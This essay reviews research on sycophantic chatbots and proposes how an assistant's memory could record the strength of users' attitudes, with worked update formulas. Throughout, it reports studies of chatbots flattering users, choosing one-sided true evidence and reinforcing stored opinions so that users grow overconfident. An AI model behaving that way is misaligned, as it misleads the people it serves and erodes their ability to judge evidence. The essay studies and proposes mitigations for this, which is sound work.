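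The researchers tested the idea on 557 people with a version of this puzzle, which the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Participants had to work out the rule, which was only that all three numbers had to be even. Everyone first saw 2-4-6. In each of three rounds, they stated a guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right. Between rounds, a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-5.1 showed them a new triple.

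| How the chatbot chose its triples | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| With no instructions on choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 |

GPT-5.1 with no instructions on choosing triples had much the same effect as the version told to confirm people's guesses. For another group, the researchers told the chatbot to praise people's thinking but gave it no instructions on choosing triples, and 11.8% of that group found the rule. So praise doesn't seem to have been what held people back.

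The evidence on confidence is stronger than the evidence on finding the rule. The gap between 14.1% and 8.4% could be due to chance (p = 0.14), and the comparison between random triples and the uninstructed chatbot was exploratory. The fall of 56.8 points is harder to interpret because people rated whatever guess they held at the time, and many were probably rating a new guess that they had little faith in. In the random group, 16% of people gave no final rating, compared with 2% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. Still, most people in every group were wrong, so losing confidence was usually the right response.

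The puzzle took about five minutes, and participants had no personal stake in the answer. Batista and Griffiths leave open whether the effect would be weaker for political or social beliefs, because these are harder to shift, or stronger, because models are more likely to avoid offending people on these topics.

### Careful reasoners can still go wrong

The woman in the example made no error of logic. Her only mistake was about how the chatbot chose its examples, which a warning might correct. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a warning is enough, using simulated users who follow Bayes' rule perfectly. They wanted to explain why some people became convinced of outlandish ideas after long conversations with chatbots.

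Each simulated user starts at 50% on some question, such as whether vaccines are safe. A round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion. The more she believes one side, the more likely she is to state it.
2. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence, each of which has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth.
3. It reports one piece. An impartial reply picks at random and reports truthfully, while a sycophantic reply makes whichever claim best supports the user's opinion, true or not.
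4. The user updates her belief.

The researchers varied the share of sycophantic replies and ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level. They counted how often users became at least 99% sure of the false answer. With these settings, each piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, so a trusting user reaches that threshold once she has heard 12 more pieces for the false answer than against it. Half of the users reached it when every reply was sycophantic. More users reached it than with an impartial chatbot even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic.

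Making the chatbot tell only the truth reduced the problem but did not remove it. Only 40% of the evidence favours the false answer, but when the chatbot has two pieces to choose from, at least one favours that answer in 64% of rounds. A fully sycophantic but truthful chatbot will therefore support a user's false answer in those rounds.

Warning users also helped, but it didn't fully solve the problem. The researchers simulated users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and worked out how sycophantic it was from its replies. These users were usually safe from a chatbot that was sycophantic most of the time, because they soon noticed. They were more at risk when between 10% and 50% of its replies were sycophantic, because the other replies made it seem worth listening to. The truthful chatbot misled warned users more often than one that made things up. Chandra and colleagues suspect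 this is because selective truths are harder to detect.

These simulations show that Ben could know his assistant tends to flatter people, check every study it cites, and still become too sure of his view because of the studies it never mentioned. We can't use them to estimate how often real people are misled, because the settings are largely arbitrary and the simulated users have no other source of information, whereas Ben can ask his doctor.

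### Political opinions

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments that tested for these effects in real political conversations. The experiments involved 3,285 people, four large language models and four topics: gun control, abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

In the first experiment described in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026), 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control and how certain they were of their view, then chatted briefly with GPT-4o and rated both again. The researchers had told one version of the chatbot to validate people's views and another to question them. A third had no special instructions, and a control group talked about owning cats and dogs.

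Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports that the sycophantic chatbot raised certainty by 4.04 percentage points and extremity by 2.68. The disagreeable chatbot lowered extremity by 2.28 points. Iyer gives no figure for its effect on certainty, but Rathje and colleagues' abstract reports that disagreeable chatbots lowered certainty too. The chatbot without instructions did not significantly increase extremity.

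These changes were small, and the experiments measured them immediately after one short conversation. People also misjudged the chatbots' bias, considering the sycophantic ones unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased.

The third experiment, with 1,183 people, tested whether validation or one-sided facts made people's attitudes more extreme and certain. Some of the sycophantic and disagreeable chatbots gave facts, while others only validated people or disagreed with them. People who talked with the sycophantic chatbot ended up with more extreme attitudes than people who talked with the disagreeable one, but only when the chatbots gave facts. Rathje and colleagues conclude that one-sided facts made attitudes more extreme and certain, while validation mainly made the conversations more enjoyable.

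That comparison doesn't show how much of the gap between the two groups came from the sycophantic chatbot's facts hardening people's views and how much came from the disagreeable chatbot's facts moderating them. Either way, the result suggests that bare agreement, as in Ben's example, matters less than a biased choice of facts. If so, removing "Great point!" from an assistant's replies would make it less pleasant to talk to but do little to reduce users' certainty.

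### Feeling in the right

Larger effects appear when people ask about their own behaviour. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 people, which they published in *Science*. In two of them, participants imagined being someone whom a Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either took that person's side or did not. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship. This table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were when the reply or the chatbot was sycophantic:

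| | In the right | Willing to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, first experiment | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, second experiment | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict | +1.04 | −0.49 |

In messages to the other person, 50% of participants apologized or admitted fault after a sycophantic reply, compared with 75% after a non-sycophantic one. In the second experiment, the researchers told some people that a human had written the reply and others that an AI had. People who thought an AI had written it trusted it less, but it influenced them just as much.

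The "in the right" rating combines position with certainty. Someone who goes from 4 to 5 may have changed their mind about who was to blame, or may hold the same view more firmly. An assistant would have to ask about position and certainty separately to tell which had happened.

The experiments also had no neutral reply because, as Cheng and colleagues explain, participants often took neutral replies as mild approval. One chatbot sided with people and the other disapproved of what they had done, so part of the gap may come from the criticism making people less confident.

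Later studies suggest that the effect of sycophancy on certainty depends heavily on what it is compared with. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one that presented several perspectives and took no side. In one experiment, 391 participants felt that the sycophantic chatbot gave them more confidence and clarity about what to do next. But in a three-week study of 1,364 people, those who talked with the sycophantic chatbot were no more certain of their views than those who talked with the neutral one, though they were more certain than people whose chatbot challenged them.

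Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found something similar when 200 people discussed policies such as a four-day working week. They found no reliable difference in how often people changed their opinion after talking with an ordinary model, two sycophantic versions, or one that put accuracy before agreement. However, people were more likely to lose confidence after talking with the accurate version than with the ordinary model. With about 50 people per version, the study could easily have missed small differences.

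An ordinary assistant may therefore contribute to overconfidence less by raising certainty than by failing to lower it. If Ben is surer about his cholesterol than he should be, a good conversation would make him less sure, but an agreeable one leaves him just as sure. A study that looked only for increases in certainty would not detect this problem.

### How a stored opinion could confirm itself

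So far the user has done all the updating, but an assistant with a memory also draws conclusions from what the user says. The two could reinforce each other. Suppose Chloe says, because someone asked, that she should probably stop eating meat:

1. The assistant stores "User wants to stop eating meat."
2. A few weeks later she asks whether lentils are filling enough. Because of the entry, the assistant adds that she is making a sound choice and gives her three facts in its favour.
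3. She becomes surer that she should stop.
4. The next time the subject comes up, she writes, "I'm definitely giving up meat."
5. The assistant stores this as confirmation of the first entry, and agrees even more readily from then on.

In the last step, the assistant makes the same mistake as Ben. It treats Chloe's second statement as fresh evidence of what she thinks, although its own agreement helped produce it. Her record now contains two entries that agree, with no note that she improvised the first or that the second followed three one-sided facts.

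Researchers have tested some of these links separately:

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A stored record leads to agreement | Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a short profile raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points on average. |
| Agreement raises certainty | Rathje and colleagues found a small rise. Ibrahim and colleagues found no difference from a neutral chatbot over three weeks. |
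| Greater certainty leads to a firmer statement | Nobody seems to have tested this with assistants. In Rucker and Dubois's experiments with hotel reviews, people often failed to pass on how certain they were. |
| The assistant stores the firmer statement as confirmation | There is no direct test. In Bensal and colleagues' study, a memory system turned a user's "I suppose" into "now understands". |
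| A firmer statement leads to more agreement | Bhalla and Gligorić found that five of six models agreed more with "probably" than with "might" on debate questions. |

No study covered here has followed the whole loop over time. Ibrahim and colleagues came closest, with 12 conversations per participant over three weeks. Certainty stayed flat or fell slightly, which is some evidence against a steady build-up. But the chatbot had no memory of earlier conversations, so it had no stored opinion to agree with, and participants could pick a different topic each time from a list of 16. Chandra and colleagues simulated users who return to the same question for 100 rounds, and in the simulation agreement led to more agreement. However, the simulation includes no stored record, and a surer user states her side more often but no more firmly.

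A proper test would randomly give some people an assistant with memory and others the same assistant without it. Over several weeks, researchers would have everyone return to the same few opinions, measure certainty before and after each conversation, and keep a copy of every entry the assistant stored. If the loop exists, certainty should rise more in the group with memory, especially for opinions that the assistant stored early.

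The loop also depends on the user coming back. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people were about 13% more willing to return to the sycophantic source, and when Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three styles of chatbot, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. But this preference may have a limit. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that making an already sycophantic chatbot more sycophantic made people enjoy it less and find it less useful.

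### Surer at the same position, or nearer the middle

If these conversations leave Chloe at 70 but much more certain, a record of her position won't show the change, just as it wouldn't for Ana after she reads the case for eating meat. Chloe may later dismiss good evidence she would once have considered, and her record won't indicate why.

Her position may also become slightly more extreme, but that would not help much. In Iyer's figures, certainty rose more than extremity did, and a shift of 2.68 points would be too small to distinguish from the random variation in one person's answers.

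A person's position and certainty can even move in opposite directions. Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give away. People first said which way they leaned. Some then discussed the decision with a chatbot that offered 63% more arguments for their leaning than against it, while others decided without a chat.

The chatbot brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, although most of the 249 experts the researchers surveyed had expected it to push people further apart. Even with the more sycophantic version, people ended up no further apart than those who had not chatted. The researchers suggest that people learn something from the arguments and discount the flattery they have come to expect.

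Yet people who had talked with the chatbot were more confident that they had made the best decision for themselves. Some of that confidence was justified, since their answers to questions with a correct solution became slightly more accurate. Decisions that depend on a person's own preferences have no correct solution against which to check that confidence.

If attitudes to meat behave like these decisions, Chloe could go from 70 to 62 while another user goes from 30 to 38, and both could become surer of their views. Less extreme attitudes are usually weaker, so an assistant given only their positions would conclude that both users had become easier to persuade. It might then press Chloe with arguments for eating meat when she had become most sure of her view.

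## How an assistant could represent attitude strength

With information that Chloe was now surer of her view, her assistant would have had less reason to press her with arguments for eating meat. The simplest way to provide this is to put a strength score beside her position, such as "70, strength 8 out of 10". Whether one number is enough depends on how closely the strength properties correlate.

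### One score or several

If certainty, importance and other properties of an attitude were all signs of one underlying strength, an assistant could simply average them. Psychologists have used factor analysis to try to find out whether they are. The method looks for a few hidden variables that would explain why many measures correlate. Eaton and colleagues, drawing partly on a 2006 review by Visser, Bizer and Krosnick, report that these analyses reliably find clusters of properties, and that the clusters are similar across studies. Because of such results, researchers have often combined properties into an index.

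However, the conclusion depends on the kind of factor analysis. In 1998 Visser measured six properties of people's attitudes to capital punishment and legalised abortion. She first ran an exploratory analysis, in which the correlations themselves determine the groups. It produced two factors. A loading near 1 means that a property goes closely with that factor:

| | Capital punishment, factor 1 | Capital punishment, factor 2 | Abortion, factor 1 | Abortion, factor 2 |
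|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | 0.78 | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Knowledge | 0.86 | 0.19 | 0.77 | 0.29 |
| Elaboration | 0.88 | 0.14 | 0.93 | 0.05 |
| Certainty | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.79 |
| Extremity | 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| Match between beliefs and feelings | 0.29 | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.84 |

Even this analysis supports using two scores instead of one. Visser then ran a confirmatory analysis on the same correlations to test whether importance and knowledge could measure the same thing. A model that treated them as the same had an RMSEA, a measure of misfit, of 0.37 for capital punishment and 0.39 for abortion. Researchers usually accept a value of 0.06 or less. A model that kept importance and knowledge separate had values of 0.03 and 0.06.

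Eaton and colleagues conclude that more factor analysis won't resolve the dispute, and suggest comparing the causes and effects of each property instead. Two properties with the same causes and effects can share a score, even if their measures correlate only loosely. By this test, certainty and importance need separate scores, since only importance predicted whether people voted. Suppose Ana scores 9 out of 10 for certainty and 3 for importance, while Dana scores 3 and 9. Both average 6, but Dana is probably more likely to act on her attitude.

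In Luttrell and colleagues' studies, certainty stabilized only one-sided attitudes, so it should raise Ana's score but not Ben's. A formula that adds points for certainty and subtracts points for ambivalence can't do this with any fixed set of weights, because greater certainty would always raise both scores.

Combined scores are still useful because averaging several imperfect measures cancels some of their errors. If Ana's assistant only needs to predict whether her view will last until spring, it can calculate a score for that purpose from the separate properties. It should store the properties rather than the score, because it could not work out the properties from the score alone.

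### Asking and observing

In 1996 the psychologist John Bassili divided measures of attitude strength into two kinds, as Miller and Peterson explain. They are self-assessments, such as how quickly people think an attitude comes to mind, and measures observed from the way people produce an answer, such as how long they take. Bassili measured extremity, ambivalence and accessibility in both ways. An index of the three observed measures predicted better than an index of the three self-assessments whether people would keep their position over time and in the face of counterarguments.

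Observing also spares the user extra questions and does not depend on how well people know themselves. Bassili concluded that researchers should prefer observed measures, but Miller and Peterson disagree. They describe a 2003 comparison by Holbrook and Krosnick in which self-assessed and observed measures of accessibility, knowledge and ambivalence hardly correlated. The two kinds of measure also predicted different outcomes, including which information people chose to read and how politically active they were. People's beliefs about their own attitudes can affect what they do even when those beliefs are mistaken.

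Bassili thought that researchers could measure certainty and importance only by asking people, because both are subjective. Miller and Peterson mention that researchers might also infer importance from how much weight an issue carries in someone's vote. They warn that this can become circular, since researchers usually measure importance to explain votes. An assistant could make the same mistake by inferring that the issue of meat is important to Ana because she keeps buying lentils, and then using that importance to predict that she will keep buying them.

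In the 2023 review *Attitude Strength*, Petty, Siev and Briñol revise Bassili's division, suggesting that researchers can measure every strength property both ways and that each measure is useful. Some of Bassili's own findings fit this view. Koriat and Adiv (2011) cite him for the claim that certainty and response speed are among the best predictors of whether an attitude will last, and he measured certainty by asking people and response speed with a timer.

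An assistant could combine the two approaches like this:

| | Asking | Observing |
|---|---|---|
| Positive and negative evaluation | "What appeals to you about giving up meat, and what puts you off?" | Reasons on each side that the user brings up in other conversations |
| Certainty | "Do you know where you stand?" and "Do you think you're right?" | Whether the user keeps the view after reading a good argument against it |
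| Importance | "How much does this matter to you?" | Whether the user goes to trouble over it or looks for more information |
| Accessibility | "Does a view come to mind straight away?" | Unsolicited opinions, or reply speed compared with the user's usual speed |

The observed measures of certainty and importance are the least reliable entries. Someone may keep a view out of stubbornness rather than certainty, or look for information because of a school assignment rather than because the issue matters to them. The assistant should also store asked and observed values separately. If Dana says her view on meat comes to mind at once but she takes a long time to state it, an average would describe neither her impression nor her speed.

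### What a record of Ben's attitude would hold

For each property, the record needs an estimate, an error and a note of provenance. The error is how far off the estimate is likely to be. If errors follow the usual bell curve, the true value lies within one error of the estimate about two times in three. In this invented record of Ben's attitude to giving up meat, the estimates run from 0 to 6:

| | Estimate | Error | Provenance |
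|---|---|---|---|
| Positive evaluation | 6 | 1 | He brought up his heart himself, on two different days |
| Negative evaluation | 3 | 1 | He answered a neutral question about what puts him off |
| Certainty | 5 | 2 | He wrote "definitely" once, just after the assistant had agreed with him |
| Importance | 3 | 2 | The assistant guessed from his questions about recipes |
| Accessibility | 4 | 2 | He mentioned his doctor's warning while asking about something else |

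The assistant can calculate an ambivalence index from the two evaluations whenever it needs one. It should also keep the user's stated position, because that is what people usually give. The provenance notes should distinguish at least four sources: remarks the user made unprompted, answers to a neutral question, answers given after the assistant argued for something, and text the assistant helped write.

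Psychology has a precedent for this. In *The Meta–Cognitive Model (MCM) of Attitudes*, Petty, Briñol and DeMarree propose that a person can link the same thing with both a positive and a negative evaluation, and can tag each as valid or not. People consult the tags when they think about their answer, while fast, automatic measures can pick up the evaluations themselves.

Ben might write, "I still love the smell of bacon, but that's just habit." The assistant could keep this evaluation in its record and add a tag showing that Ben doesn't stand by it. If it deleted the evaluation, it would fail to predict that he might buy bacon. Keeping it as one of his reasons for eating meat would misrepresent him. A tag would also be useful after someone changes their mind, since an old attitude can leave traces that the person no longer reports.

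### The user's certainty and the assistant's confidence

The entry for Ben's certainty contains two numbers that are easy to confuse. The 5 means that Ben is probably quite sure of his view, and the error of 2 means that this estimate is imprecise. In an entry such as "wants to give up meat, confidence 0.9", the number could describe either Ben's certainty or the assistant's, and a model given the entry later couldn't determine which.

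All four combinations can occur:

| | The assistant has good evidence | The assistant is guessing |
|---|---|---|
| The user is certain | Ana has said on three separate days that she knows what she thinks | Ana once wrote "no question" about a related fact |
| The user is unsure | Dana told a friend she isn't sure that eating meat is wrong, and told the assistant the same | Chloe wrote "I suppose so", perhaps to be polite |

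Dana's assistant would gain nothing by asking again how sure she is, but it could discuss the question itself with her if she wants help. Chloe may be unsure or just polite, so her assistant shouldn't rely on her remark.

An assistant that records only the error in its estimate can also fail to distinguish a lack of evidence from a user whose answers really do vary. Suppose Ben rates his position five times, as 70, 45, 72, 40 and 68. The average is 59, and his answers typically fall about 15 points from it. With five answers the assistant can estimate his average to within about 7 points, and with 20 it could do so to within 3 or 4. But his next answer would still typically fall about 15 points from the average, however often the assistant had asked. The record should therefore include the spread of a user's answers as well as the error in their estimated average.

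### Updating the estimate when Ana says 40

Suppose Ana's record gives her position as 70 with an error of 8, which is roughly what two earlier answers would leave if each had an error of 12. She now says 40, again with an error of 12. The standard way to combine two uncertain measurements gives more weight to the one with the smaller error:

new estimate = old estimate + K × (answer − old estimate)

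K = old error² / (old error² + answer error²)

Here K is 64 / (64 + 144), or about 0.31. The estimate moves 31% of the way from 70 to 40, which takes it to 61, and its error falls to 6.7.

Now suppose the assistant had just spent ten minutes arguing for 40. Her answer is then weaker evidence of what she will think next month, and the assistant could account for this by doubling the answer's error to 24. K falls to 64 / (64 + 576), or 0.1, and the new estimate is 67, with an error of 7.6.

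The choice of 24 is arbitrary. A company could replace it with a measured value by comparing what users say right after an argument with what they say some weeks later. A larger error is also a crude correction, because it treats the argument's influence as random when its direction is known. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 study of British policies, about 11 points of the AI's effect had faded months later. If Ana's case were similar, the assistant could add those 11 points back and treat her 40 as 51. With an error of 12, the new estimate would be 64. But arguments move some people more than others, so the error should probably rise as well.

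Discounting Ana's answer has a cost if she has really changed her mind. In this table she says 40 again in each of the next three months, unprompted and with an error of 12:

| | Answer counted in full | Answer discounted | Discounted, allowing for drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the conversation | 61 | 67 | 67 |
| One month later | 56 | 59 | 55 |
| Two months later | 53 | 55 | 48 |
| Three months later | 51 | 52 | 44 |

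Discounting the doubtful answer does little harm. By the third month, the estimates with and without the discount are only a point or so apart, because later answers that Ana gave unprompted have outweighed the doubtful one. If she had gone back to 70 after a month, the discounted estimate would have been closer, at 68 rather than 63.

Most of the delay, however, comes from the formula's assumption that all of Ana's answers measure one unchanging attitude. Under that assumption, the estimate is still above the midpoint after she has answered 40 four times. The last column instead allows her attitude to drift by about 8 points a month. Before each new answer, the assistant adds 8² to the square of its error, which gives recent answers more weight. With this change, the estimate crosses the midpoint in the second month.

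The assistant could allow little drift for a one-sided attitude that the user is certain of and cares about, and more for a weak or mixed one. It could also use accessibility to help set the error assigned to each answer. No study has yet established how many points of drift go with a given level of certainty, so these settings would begin as guesses.

A small allowance for drift would make the assistant slowest to notice when a strong attitude changes. It could guard against this by checking whether new answers keep falling on the same side of the estimate. If Ana gives two unprompted answers of 40, their average is about 2.4 standard errors below the estimate of 67, a gap that would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. The assistant would then do better to start again from those two answers, with an estimate of 40 and an error of 8.5, than to keep averaging them with her earlier ones.

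If Ana asks for a steak recipe, the assistant should give her one, whatever her record contains. It should use the estimate only when it has to assume something she hasn't told it, such as what she wants in next week's meal plan.

### Guessing strength from what people write

Users won't answer five questions about every topic, so it would help if an assistant could infer attitude strength from ordinary text. Mahmud, Fei and colleagues tried this with Twitter users in *Computational Models for Attitude and Actions Prediction* (2017). They surveyed 751 people who had mentioned Delta Airlines and 447 who had mentioned Fitbit. They collected up to 3,200 of each person's tweets and trained a model to predict the survey answers from the tweets' words and emotional tone, and from how often and for how long the person had mentioned the brand.

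They scored the model by AUC. For certainty, this is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen person with high certainty above one with low certainty. A coin toss would score 0.5:

| | Delta | Fitbit |
|---|---|---|
| Liking for the brand | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Persistence | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Certainty | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Accessibility | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Resistance | 0.52 | 0.52 |

The model predicted to some extent who liked a brand, but it could hardly predict how strongly they held that opinion. Mahmud and colleagues suggest that the tweets may not have contained information about strength, or that people may not have answered the strength questions reliably.

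The survey questions are another likely reason. The survey measured persistence by asking how long people had used the brand and, for Delta, also how often, but the answers describe customer behavior. It measured resistance by asking whether people would switch if the service got worse or more expensive, but a customer who leaves after a price rise may not have changed their opinion. For accessibility, it asked "How well do you remember your attitude about Delta Airlines?" The answer is a self-assessment, so even predicting it perfectly might reveal little about how quickly the attitude comes to mind.

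A current language model would probably do better than this one, which mostly counted words. Researchers would still have to check its predictions against users' own answers and later behaviour, not just against another model's rating of the text. Mahmud and colleagues built their predictions into a tool that lets customer service agents choose whom to contact, such as people who like a brand and have a fairly persistent attitude, and such a tool can serve the company more than the customer.

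### A confidence score for the agent's own opinions

Some newer memory systems store a number that looks like certainty. *Hindsight is 20/20* (Latimer, Boschi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called Hindsight that sorts an AI agent's memories into four groups: facts about the world, the agent's own experiences, neutral summaries of people and things, and the agent's opinions. Each opinion has a confidence score from 0 to 1, which the system adjusts when it receives supporting or contradicting evidence. In one example, the agent has a confidence of 0.85 in the opinion that Python is better for data science.

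That score measures the agent's confidence in its own opinions. The system would presumably store Ana's view that she should stop eating meat as a fact about her, with no measure of how firmly she holds it. If the agent formed the opinion that Ana is a committed vegetarian, a score of 0.85 would describe the agent's confidence in that opinion, not the strength of her commitment.

Latimer and colleagues tested Hindsight on LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about long conversations. A fairly small open model answered 39.0% of the questions correctly when given the full conversations and 83.6% with Hindsight. A larger model with Hindsight reached 91.4%. LongMemEval tests recall, so a system could answer every question correctly and still store Chloe's 70 in the same way as Ana's.

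Hindsight's separation of evidence from opinion would still be a good basis for the record proposed here, since it lets a developer check the evidence behind an opinion. But the score could mislead the agent if it counted every later statement from Ana as support. The system would also need to record which of those statements followed the agent's own arguments.

### When to use a stored preference

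Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, tested whether models know when a stored preference is relevant. Their benchmark, RPEval, pairs a preference with a request, and the model must decide whether to ignore the preference, let it support a more general answer, or let it dominate. For example, a liking for music with a strong beat should not affect a request for something to fall asleep to. The researchers generated 8,255 such pairs with GPT-4.1 and checked a test set of 953 by hand. This table shows how often people and models chose correctly when they saw one preference at a time:

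| | Should ignore | Should support | Should dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86% | 100% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 84% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% | 78% | 82% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28% | 34% | 96% |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 58% | 82% |

The models used irrelevant preferences most of the time, despite instructions to judge whether each one applied. The smallest model in the table was the worst at ignoring preferences, which does not fit Feng and colleagues' conclusion that more capable models are worse at this. The newest model tested was GPT-5, from 2025, so current models may do better.

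The researchers also built a method based on how a user with a given preference would have worded the request if they wanted the assistant to apply that preference. It raised accuracy by about 35% and fixed nearly 80% of the failures they had collected from a commercial assistant.

RPEval varies how relevant a preference is to the request, but not how strongly the user holds it. If it paired the preference "Thinks she should stop eating meat" with the request "Where should I take my parents for dinner?", the correct answer would be the same for Ana and Chloe. But the preference might reasonably be the main factor in Ana's answer, while in Chloe's it should at most add a restaurant to the list. Researchers could extend the benchmark by writing several versions of each preference that differ only in certainty, importance or ambivalence, and asking people which answer suits each version.

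### Deciding whether to ask

*What Don't I Know About User's Preferences?* (An, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) argues that a home assistant should know why it is uncertain before it acts. It might be relying on what other people prefer, it might never have seen this user in this situation, or the user might have no fixed preference. If the assistant lacks evidence, it should ask. If it has plenty of evidence and the user's choices still vary, more questions won't help, and the assistant could choose something easy to reverse or alternate between acceptable options.

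The paper also proposes that assistants explain a suggestion by citing the evidence for it, for instance that the user accepted it on the last three workdays, and let the user reply that this is only true when they are alone. Users could then see what a suggestion is based on, and they are best placed to correct it. This is a vision paper with no experiments, so it doesn't show whether an assistant can reliably distinguish a user like Ben, who varies, from one like Chloe, about whom it knows very little.

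For the decision to ask, there is a tested method. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, had a language model list several things a user might want and weigh each one by how well it fitted the conversation. The model then simulates the user's answers to possible questions and estimates how much better it could act after hearing them. It asks only if the expected improvement, minus the cost of the user's time, beats acting at once. In a simple case:

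value of asking = chance the answer changes the decision × loss avoided − cost of asking

Suppose that asking Ben what appeals to him about giving up meat, and what puts him off, takes attention he values at £1. If he wants a recipe for tonight, there may be a 10% chance that his answers would lead the assistant to a different one and spare him a disappointment he would pay £3 to avoid. The expected benefit is 30p, so it isn't worth asking. If he is about to pay for a year of vegetarian meal deliveries, there may be a 20% chance that his answers would save him £500. The expected benefit is £100, so the assistant should ask. If he could cancel after a week and lose only £10, the expected benefit would fall to £2.

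Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested the method on simulated cooking tasks in which each user had hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. The method satisfied 56% to 59% of these preferences, compared with 44% for a model that other researchers had trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions as that model. It also did about 6 points better than an assistant that always asked. In a separate test with ambiguous questions, it asked less when users could correct its answer afterwards. Ordinary reasoning models tended to ask fewer questions when they had more time to think, apparently because they used the time to improve their answer.

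The users in these tests were language models with fixed preferences, so a question could only reveal those preferences. Real people may form a preference while they answer, as the slow answerers in Hodges and Wilson's study seem to have done. An assistant might then record a view that its question helped create. It should consider this risk when deciding whether to ask, though nobody has yet tried to measure it.

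### What to do when all three say 40

Ana, Ben and Chloe each went from 70 to 40 after talking with the assistant, but an assistant with these records would treat them differently.

Because Ana had a settled view and the assistant had just argued against it, the assistant should lower its estimate only to about 67 and leave her meal plan as it is unless she asks for a change. It should tell her which arguments it left out, then avoid the subject for a few weeks before asking her a neutral question. If she answers 40 then and again later, the assistant should accept that she has changed her mind and plan accordingly. If she says she is certain of her new view, the assistant should record that, along with the fact that it supplied most of the arguments. It should still correct her if she is wrong about iron, because none of these numbers measures whether a claim is true.

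Ben's 40 probably reflects the other side of an attitude that was mixed all along. The assistant should keep both his worry about his heart and his dread of cooking in the record, whatever his latest answer. Before he signs up for a year of deliveries, it should ask him about both and mention any monthly plan. If his answers keep varying, it can stop trying to find out which one shows his true attitude and plan some dinners of each kind.

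The assistant should record both of Chloe's answers as things she said, note that she gave one because someone asked and the other after an argument, and give both error margins so wide that neither affects its suggestions. It doesn't need to find out what she thinks about meat until something depends on it. When she asks what to cook for her parents, it can ask what they like to eat.

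## Objections to modelling a user's attitude strength

An assistant that asks Chloe what her parents like to eat doesn't need to know how strongly she feels about meat, and perhaps it never needs to know. Even if it sometimes does, there are reasons to think it shouldn't find out, or shouldn't act on what it finds.

### Why not ignore the user's opinion?

The case for doing without a record of strength has three steps:

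1. An assistant is sycophantic when a user's opinion affects an answer that shouldn't depend on it.
2. Developers can prevent this by getting the assistant to ignore the opinion.
3. An assistant that ignores an opinion has no use for a record of its strength.

There is good evidence for the second step, although simply telling a model to ignore the user often fails. When Bhalla and Gligorić told the models in their SWAY study not to be sycophantic, some agreed with the user less, but Llama 4 Scout agreed more. The instruction helped least when the user sounded certain. The researchers then tried a longer procedure, with ten worked examples. The model noted what the user was suggesting, considered what it would say if the user had suggested the opposite, answered from general knowledge, answered again as if the user had suggested nothing, and then gave its final answer.

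With this procedure, four of the six models scored within 0.1 of zero even when the user said "certainly", so the user's remark hardly affected their answers. Gemma still leaned towards the user, with a score of 0.37. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored −0.37, so it still contradicted users who sounded sure.

Rewording the user's message can also reduce sycophancy. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) took 40 debatable questions, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. They wrote each one as a question and as ten statements, ranging from plain claims to "I am convinced that". Two language models rated the replies for sycophancy. Replies to questions scored close to zero, while replies to statements scored higher, especially when the user sounded convinced. Having the model turn a statement into a question before answering reduced sycophancy more than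 telling it not to be sycophantic. Sycophancy fell further when a separate model did the rewriting and passed on only the question.

Hiding the user's opinion from the model apparently works better than asking the model to disregard it. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, gave two older models both sides of 60 disputes, such as one between flatmates about washing up. Both models tended to favour the side labelled "my side". When the researchers told GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic, it became biased against the user. The best results came from showing each model the verdict of a copy of itself that had seen the parties identified only by labels such as "Person D" and "Person Q". The models adopted the copy's verdict in 85% and 79% of cases, though somewhat more readily when it favoured the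 user.

Bhalla and Gligorić tested these methods on questions with no settled answer, as did Dubois and colleagues, so it isn't quite right to say that the methods suit questions of fact but not questions of opinion. But the answer to a question about couples and their mother tongues still doesn't depend on who is asking, whereas the answer to "Should I pay for a year of vegetarian meal deliveries?" does. If Ben wanted the opposite of what he wants, a good adviser would give him different advice, so the first step of the argument doesn't apply to him.

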